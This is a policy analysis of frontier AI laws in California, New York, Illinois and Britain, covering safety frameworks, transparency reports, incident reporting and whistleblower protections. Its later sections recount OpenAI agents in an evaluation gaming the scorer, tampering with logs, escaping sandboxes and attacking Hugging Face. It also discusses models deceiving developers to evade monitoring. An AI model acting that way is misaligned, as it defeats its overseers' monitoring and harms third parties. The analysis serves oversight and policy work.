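California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor keeping some kind of numerical threshold. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that fits the purposes of California's law. New York's new office will include any recommended changes in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same from 2029.

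None of these bodies can change the threshold itself. New York's office can make rules to implement the law, which might let it settle how developers should count computation, but its rules cannot override a number in the statute. To change that number, legislators would have to pass another bill and get it past the governor. The later law is less flexible on this point than S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have let a state agency reset the computation threshold by regulation from 2027.

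The British proposals, by contrast, would leave details of their coverage to later regulations. ControlAI's draft lists the kinds of skills and resources of concern, but ministers would specify them in regulations and could add others. The October amendment to the cyber bill also depends on later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world.

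Ministers could respond to distillation faster than a state legislature, but they could also fail to make the regulations, as with the AI powers in the Crime and Policing Act. Until they acted, no developer would know whether it was covered. Parliament could avoid much of this by setting an initial threshold of 10^26 in an Act and letting ministers change it with a vote of both Houses. Developers would then have a rule from the first day, and if ministers didn't update it, the old number would still apply.

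## Transparency duties

A transparency duty requires a company to disclose what it does about a risk, while a safety duty requires it to limit the risk. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the developer had only a transparency duty, it could publish that result and release the model the same day. Under a safety duty, it would have to fix the model or withhold it.

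The three state laws consist mainly of transparency duties, but they also require large developers to do what they promise. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains S.B. 53's disclosure rules, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state chooses the topics that the framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much to promise. If the developer in the example had promised in its framework never to release a model with that ability, the release would break the law. If it had promised only to consider extra safeguards, the release might well be legal.

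California's legislators knew this was a modest demand. In the bill's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they wrote that they wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". They did not make due care a legal duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

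### Frameworks and release reports

In all three states, a large developer's safety framework must cover the same ten topics:

1. How the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice.
2. The thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. The safeguards it applies after assessing those abilities.
4. How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
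5. Its use of outside assessors.
6. When it updates the framework, and how it decides that it has substantially modified a model.
7. How it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering.
8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
9. The internal management that makes sure all this happens.
10. How it handles catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

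A developer must explain its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. The sixth topic also gives it some control over a separate duty, the transparency report, which is required only for a new or substantially modified model. A company that updates a model every few weeks can therefore influence how often it has to report.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The rule does not require them to publish before the change takes effect, so a company could apparently loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version and tell the public up to 30 days after the change. The model's transparency report might reveal the change sooner.

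Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The basic report covers the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions.

Large developers must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include this in a system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a new model. Because developers can publish the report when they release the model, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

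### Internal use, redactions and false statements

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement covers only assessments the company has made. The framework must describe how the company assesses these risks, but a company that commits to few assessments will have little to summarize. The summaries are also exempt from public records laws, so outside researchers cannot get copies through records requests.

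Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction first. The unredacted version is mainly useful to an attorney general who investigates later.

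The ban on false statements extends beyond these documents, and its wording is broad enough to cover a blog post or an executive's interview. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

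| | S.B. 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | S.B. 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Transparency reports begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 (unclear) |
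| Format of published risk summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Who can change the three-month schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
| Redactions | Allowed, with reasons | Same | Same |
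| False or misleading statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same |

The wording of the Illinois Act leaves it unclear when companies must start publishing transparency reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the reports among the duties that begin in 2028, but the clause in the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text gives no date, and the Act as a whole takes effect a year earlier. The difference will probably matter little to companies that already publish these reports for California.

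Illinois's machine-readable format could let researchers use software to compare the risk summaries for dozens of models instead of reading hundreds of pages. Legislators wanted the format to help people verify companies' claims, but it mainly makes the claims easier to compare.

### What companies published in California's first year

Only California's law was in force during 2026. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyber attacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

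By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision. The institute linked the new frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

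The most thorough scoring exercise, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), came out just before S.B. 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

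These marks are harsh for a young field, and the criteria are much stricter than California's law. A company that scored 18% could still comply with the law if it addressed the ten topics. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practices found among its peers. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects what companies have chosen to promise, since at least one competitor has already promised more.

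The best evidence on what happened after the law took effect comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether a reader could tell from each company's own account of a revision which commitments had changed. Where companies gave an account, they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. They mentioned about half of these only in general terms, such as by naming a type of commitment without saying whether it had become stronger or weaker, and did not mention the rest at all.

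Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The later version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Across all the revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them.

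S.B. 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse. The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, no other person independently checked it, and the models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

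xAI's revision between December 2025 and June 2026 raises a more direct question about compliance. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published account of them, although California by then required a justification for any material modification. This does not prove a breach. The law does not define "material modification", and xAI might have published a justification somewhere that the search missed or kept a separate framework for legal purposes.

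Anthropic keeps a compliance framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can break a voluntary policy without breaking the framework it published under California law. Anthropic lists the changes it has made to its compliance framework since December 2025, but it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them. California requires companies to publish the current version but does not say that they must keep old ones available.

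### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken S.B. 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

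OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company considered the safeguards necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

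Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for S.B. 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even OpenAI's previous model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified the framework before the release. OpenAI had instead explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

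The dispute shows why the duty to comply with a framework matters separately from the ban on false statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its interpretation, the good-faith exception would protect its statements about its compliance. But the duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. In contract cases, courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but S.B. 53 does not say whether they should do so here. Before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues noted that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

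The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. That reply left other developers without guidance on how closely they had to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release and publishing a justification. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law required so little.

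### Britain and the Seoul commitments

British ministers have relied on similar promises without a law behind them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

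That last promise goes further than anything S.B. 53 requires a company to write. But no one can take a company to court for breaking it, and it is hard to find out whether companies have kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found that some signatories had published frameworks, but it could not establish how far they had implemented them. Where it recorded substantial implementation, it relied on the companies' own survey answers.

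In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model available to the public that March, calling it experimental, but published the first safety document for it about three weeks later, with little detail. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers.

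Both positions were arguable, because the companies had promised in Seoul to be open but had not set a deadline for each model. The parliamentarians had good reason to complain that people were using the model before they could read about its risks. Google's answer about testing did not address the delay, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late.

California's law would have made the case much simpler, assuming the model passed the computation threshold, because the transparency report would have been due by the day of release. Google might have relied on the exception for models given to outside testers, but that exception would be hard to apply to a product that ordinary people were using for their own purposes.

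Britain gets some of the benefit of California's law because people there can read the frameworks and system cards on companies' websites. British officials do not automatically get the confidential summaries of internal use. New York's office may share its summaries with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, but it is not required to. In November 2026, Burnham asked for developers to be open about risks, something they had largely promised already in Seoul.

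### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Supporters of transparency laws expect disclosure to make companies more careful. Whether it does depends on whether competent people read what companies publish, can check it, and impose consequences when a company breaks a promise.

The public documents do have competent readers. The Midas Project made its complaint within about a week of OpenAI's release, and Stelling and colleagues produced 780 scores, with reasons for each. But these readers work for nonprofits and universities, and no law guarantees them the money or staff to continue.

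The confidential summaries are a bigger worry because, although all three laws require a state body to review incident reports, none explicitly requires it to review the internal-use summaries. In California, the summaries go to an office that mostly deals with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. If nobody there understands the assessments, there may be no one outside the company who can check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could reuse redacted versions of these summaries in public reports, which would let outside experts read at least part of them.

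A reader can easily see whether a transparency report exists and includes the required headings, but usually can't see whether a company ran its tests properly or ignored an inconvenient result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex fits that description. It was possible only because OpenAI had published both the model's risk rating and the framework, and even then outsiders could not settle how autonomous the model was. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, are the main attempt to verify compliance systematically.

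*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more optimistic. It accepts that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports leave a written record that regulators could use later. This argument is persuasive for outright lies but less so for vague statements, which are hard to prove false even years later.

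The maximum fine for a first violation in all three states is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore laws on disclosing training data if the penalty is lower than the copyright or privacy liability that an honest disclosure could bring. Frontier developers could face a similar incentive, because a frank risk assessment might become evidence against them if the model later caused harm. But a missing transparency report is easy to notice, so developers are more likely to publish bland reports than none.

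Bad publicity probably matters more than the fine, especially for companies that sell to cautious businesses and governments. It may explain why OpenAI answered the Midas Project in such detail. But publicity works best when a promise is clear enough for a journalist to explain how the company broke it.

#### Complying by promising little

The most serious objection to the state laws is that they may punish a careful company for an ambitious promise and leave its vaguer competitor alone. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, every specific promise becomes a legal risk. A company that commits to delaying a release if a model passes a particular test could break the law by going ahead, while one that commits only to "consider" a delay could go ahead legally.

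Before S.B. 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let the industry lower its standards together.

The evidence that the law has made this worse is weaker. In Zhu's comparison, 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before 2026 weakened or removed them, compared with 72% in later revisions. Companies were already weakening their commitments before California could fine them for breaking one. They also added 173 new commitments across all the revisions, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision, so a framework could become longer and cover more subjects while its older commitments became weaker.

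The laws limit this tactic a little. A company can't leave out a difficult topic, and competitors' frameworks show what it could have promised. New York's stricter wording should make the emptiest language riskier from 2027, and the state's new office can require further disclosures. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, which would make it harder to weaken one unnoticed.

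None of these measures would make a company promise more. To do that, legislators would have to impose safety duties by setting minimum commitments, such as a level of risk at which every developer must withhold a model. Newsom vetoed a bill that contained such duties, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to remove its ban on releasing unsafe models.

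## Incident reports, whistleblowers and investigations

Governments usually rely on someone to tell them when a frontier model has done something dangerous. The developer knows the most, since it holds the records of what the model did, but it also has the most to lose by reporting. The three state laws therefore require developers to report certain incidents, and California and Illinois also protect some employees who go to the authorities themselves. Britain has no incident-reporting or whistleblower rules specifically for frontier AI, although one clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers powers over incidents involving AI agents.

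### What developers must report

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is any of these:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
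4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

The first three depend on harm that has already happened. Suppose hackers copy the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and the developer knows they can now run it without its safeguards. None of the three states requires a report if nobody has been hurt. The developer also doesn't have to report a near miss, such as a model helping an extremist design a pathogen when the police arrest him before he releases it.

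S.B. 53 has a second, broader definition of an incident, which includes a theft of weights that leads to the damage or loss of property. This definition appears only in the chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the law protects.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. A developer can easily tell whether someone has been injured, and an emergency office that received a report every time a model misbehaved in testing would soon stop reading them. But a rule that covers only injuries gives the authorities little warning. Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it is also the vaguest. The laws do not define the baseline from which a risk must have "materially increased", and the developer makes the first judgment about whether it has.

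### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
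| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois postponed its main transparency duties until 2028 but did not postpone this one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the later date only for transparency reporting and audits.

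When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how many days it lasts. A developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its engineers finish working out what happened, which might take weeks. The wording in New York and Illinois leaves less room for this argument, because the period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not reached a conclusion.

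The report can be very short. Developers must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. They may send an amended report if they learn more, but none of the laws requires them to. In Illinois, the report goes to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, so the official who can sue the developer sees it immediately. In New York, the new office only has to consider passing reports on to the attorney general.

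Members of the public can also report incidents. State officials must review developers' reports but may ignore those from anyone else. All reports are exempt from public records laws, and the annual summaries will contain only anonymized, combined figures. If a state receives only two reports in a year, its summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the companies.

Each law also lets a federal rule replace the state's reporting requirements if the state finds that rule at least roughly as strict. New York State Senate adds that a developer using this option must send the state a copy of any federal incident report at the same time. Without that condition, a state that accepted a federal substitute could stop receiving incident reports.

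### Employees who go to the authorities

A developer that decides an event does not meet the definition of a reportable incident will not report it, and officials will probably never learn about the decision. An employee who disagrees may be their only other source of information.

California protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken S.B. 53, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it.

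Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and share concerns every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

If a whistleblower case reaches court, the employee only has to show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is over, and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

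The main weakness of S.B. 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee. An engineer who builds test environments and notices that one of them leaks may not qualify, because the job may not include responsibility for assessing catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but it is less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no law. S.B. 53 also does not list journalists among those to whom employees can make protected reports. Daniel Kokotajlo told MPs in October that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements about OpenAI. The law's protections would mostly not have covered that situation.

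Illinois copied California's rules on who may report concerns, about what and to whom, and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients. It left out California's provisions on proof, temporary relief and legal fees. The Act does not list retaliation among the violations for which the attorney general can seek a penalty, and it gives individuals no right to sue over violations. It therefore provides little means of enforcing its whistleblower protections, and an employee who lost a job would probably have to rely on the state's older, general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves intact.

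New York's final law has no whistleblower section, as MultiState noted, but the state's general labor law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor who tests models might well be better protected under that law than under California's AI-specific rules. However, only California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

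#### British employment law

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects British whistleblowers in every industry. It covers workers in any job, including employees and many agency staff and contractors. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people, and it can arise abroad, so a researcher in London who learned of a dangerous experiment in San Francisco could qualify.

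If an employer dismisses someone for a protected disclosure, an employment tribunal can award compensation without the usual upper limit. Contract terms that bar such disclosures are void.

The difficulty is finding someone outside the company to tell. The Act makes it fairly easy to go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have listed for a particular subject, but Britain has no frontier AI regulator to list. A worker worried about personal data can go to the Information Commissioner, but one who thinks a model could help make a nerve agent has no obvious place to go. MPs are prescribed persons too, but only for subjects that ministers have assigned to another body. Going to a journalist is riskier because the worker has to meet extra conditions, such as having good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up.

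California therefore gives whistleblowers a better route to the authorities, while British law protects more people and covers a wider range of dangers. But most of the people who train frontier models for American companies work in the United States, outside the reach of British tribunals.

The Commons business committee listed whistleblower protection among Britain's gaps in November 2026. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has for years proposed a public Office of the Whistleblower to receive concerns from workers in every industry and protect those who raise them. As a smaller change, ministers could use secondary legislation to make AISI a prescribed person for risks from frontier models. AISI has the expertise to understand such disclosures, but companies could trust it somewhat less if it took on this role.

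### The AI agent clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would require a regulated organization, such as a water company or a large data center, to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant cyber incident and to send a full report within 72 hours. This duty would fall on the organization whose systems were attacked, regardless of who or what attacked them.

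On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP and opposition spokesman, tried to bring AI into these rules by proposing an amendment on incidents involving autonomous or adaptive systems, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). It would have drawn attention to "failure modes not previously observed" in a sector, including near misses, which even the state laws mostly leave out. MPs debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and then sent it to the Lords.

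OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. The government tabled its clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan raised the idea in a written statement. The Lords agreed to the clause at report stage on 26 October.

The clause mainly gives ministers power to make regulations. It concerns incidents in which AI agents affect the essential and digital services that the bill regulates, regardless of the model's capability or the developer's size. Telecompaper described the aim as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and stopping them from happening again. The powers include inspecting AI companies, including foreign ones, and testing their systems, backed by penalties. Smith complained that the government had "quietly tabled" the clause.

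Ministers would also define key terms in the regulations. They will presumably have to decide how much a system must do without human direction to count as an agent, and whether a failed attack counts as an incident. The bill as introduced capped penalties for regulated organizations at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the regulations used a similar scale, a developer could face far larger penalties in Britain than in the three states, where the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

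The clause's most important restriction is that it covers only regulated services, and members were unsure which services that includes. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service. They wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents, according to their explanatory note in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Lord Clement-Jones also proposed emergency shutdown powers in an amendment to the bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that the minister had defended the narrow scope of the existing rules when peers debated the bill on 14 July, saying "We regulate only where we must".

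#### The complaint about scrutiny

Peers complained that the clause had come too late for Parliament to examine it properly, and the timetable supports them. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill four months before the clause existed. Peers had a week between its publication and the decision, with no committee stage to examine it. The Commons did not reach it until 24 November, when MPs considered all the Lords amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 28 November, Business Quarter still described the bill as on its way through Parliament.

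The government replied that it would consult before making regulations, and that both Houses would have to approve them under the affirmative procedure. Consultation would be useful because companies and researchers could comment on the definitions, which matter more than the clause itself. The vote is a weaker safeguard, since members cannot amend regulations and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979.

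Ministers could not have shown MPs a response to the attack on Hugging Face in June, because the attack took place three weeks after the bill left the Commons. But Spencer had raised the general problem in February, and the government took more than three months after the attack to produce a clause. It could have shown peers a draft in September, even an incomplete one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

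The July 2026 episode is a good test of all these rules because it was serious and well documented but injured nobody. The best account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, with agents in separate sandboxes (test environments meant to be isolated). Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent several days working together to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. METR found that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models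 and data, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

At least one agent refused to take part. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, that agent inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face to run code there.

#### Under California's law

S.B. 53 was in force, and OpenAI was almost certainly a frontier developer using a frontier model. Most of the law's definition of an incident did not apply. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but the third kind of incident also requires "death or bodily injury", and there was none. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the law's routes to catastrophe, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if the agents had reached any model weights at Hugging Face, that would not have counted without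 an injury.

The remaining rule covers deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", so breaking into another company does not qualify by itself. Tampering with OpenAI's logs does look like an attempt to subvert its monitoring. The law covers a model that "uses" deception to subvert controls, which seems to include failed attempts. It is less clear whether tricking the scorer counts, since a scoring system measures performance and is not obviously one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

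The exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. The incident began in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tested whether models could exploit software flaws. The exception should therefore not apply unless OpenAI also designed ExploitGym to see whether agents would falsify the company's records.

The hardest phrase to apply is "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' behavior seems to demonstrate a higher risk, because hundreds of them coordinated for days, left their test environment and attacked a real company, while some interfered with the records that would have shown what they were doing. The same behavior could have killed people if the target had been a hospital network. OpenAI could argue in good faith that agents trying to cheat on a test had misbehaved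 but showed no real prospect of causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI probably had to report the episode to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If its staff found the tampering on 10 July, for example, the report would have been due by 25 July. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nothing suggests that anyone's life was in imminent danger. Hugging Face had no duty to report because it did not develop the model, but it could have used the channel open to the public. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. The state sued over the episode in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

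The agents' break-in at another company is the most alarming part of the case, but the duty to report it depends on what they did to OpenAI's own records. If they had attacked Hugging Face without altering logs or deceiving anyone at OpenAI, California's law would probably not have required a report.

#### Under the New York and Illinois laws

Neither duty begins until January 2027. If the same thing happened in July 2027, the definition would raise the same questions, but the deadline would be much shorter. Staff who found the tampering on 10 July would have to report it by 13 July, when the agents would still be active. California might hear nothing until almost two weeks after the attack had ended. OpenAI would have to report to the new office in New York, and to the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

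The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made it easier to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. It covered a frontier model acting autonomously, without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack fits both descriptions, whether or not the agents deceived OpenAI. Governor Hochul's negotiators kept the bill's 72-hour deadline but replaced its definition, which may have mattered more, with California's.

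#### Under British rules

Developing the agents did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack to the British government. Existing cyber security rules apply to organizations because of the services they run, and OpenAI's test environment was not a service that customers relied on. Hugging Face is more likely to be covered, because the rules include some cloud computing services offered in Britain from abroad. If it was covered, and the disruption was large enough, it would have had to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. Data protection law might have required the same if the agents had reached the personal data of people in Britain. In either case the duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, which could see what had happened to its own systems but not which agents had done it or why.

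It is unclear whether the AI agent clause would change the result. It was not in force at the time, and there are still no regulations under it. If ministers defined the regulated services to include a platform like Hugging Face, they could inspect OpenAI after a similar attack. Otherwise, the clause would not apply to the incident that seems to have prompted it.

It would do more if the agents had broken into the systems of a hospital trust in Manchester and delayed treatment, injuring a patient. Under the bill, the trust would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours, but it might think criminals were responsible. OpenAI's records would show that its agents were, and the clause could let British officials inspect those records. California's law would also require a report, because loss of control had caused bodily injury, and nothing in the definition says the injury must happen in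 California. Unless the new regulations also required developers to report, an emergency office in Sacramento could learn the cause before anyone in the British government did.

### Finding out what went wrong

Officials can learn from an incident report that something happened, but not why, and the state laws give them few ways to find out. The incident sections do not give the agencies power to question staff, demand transcripts or test the model. An attorney general has separate powers to investigate a suspected breach of the law, but these are not meant for working out how to prevent another accident. New York's office could go a little further by making rules that require "post-critical safety incident information".

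OpenAI decided whether to let outside investigators examine the July episode, and on what terms. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Greenblatt, on contract from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted. The findings embarrassed the company, which is some evidence that it did not control the findings.

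METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests training versions of a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears.

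This last step could be very expensive for a large model, but the search of the training data seems essential. If training had often rewarded agents for cheating, a stronger sandbox would contain the problem without fixing it. OpenAI's next model might learn the same habit and find another way out. Nobody can tell from a "short and plain statement" which of these explanations is right.

One commenter on the LessWrong page objected to OpenAI's terms for access and wanted legislators to require such investigations for incidents above a certain severity. The commenter wanted them modelled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The board can examine wreckage and take evidence without an airline's permission. It does not decide who is legally liable, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to be frank. An AI equivalent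 would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for, or have recently left, the companies it would investigate.

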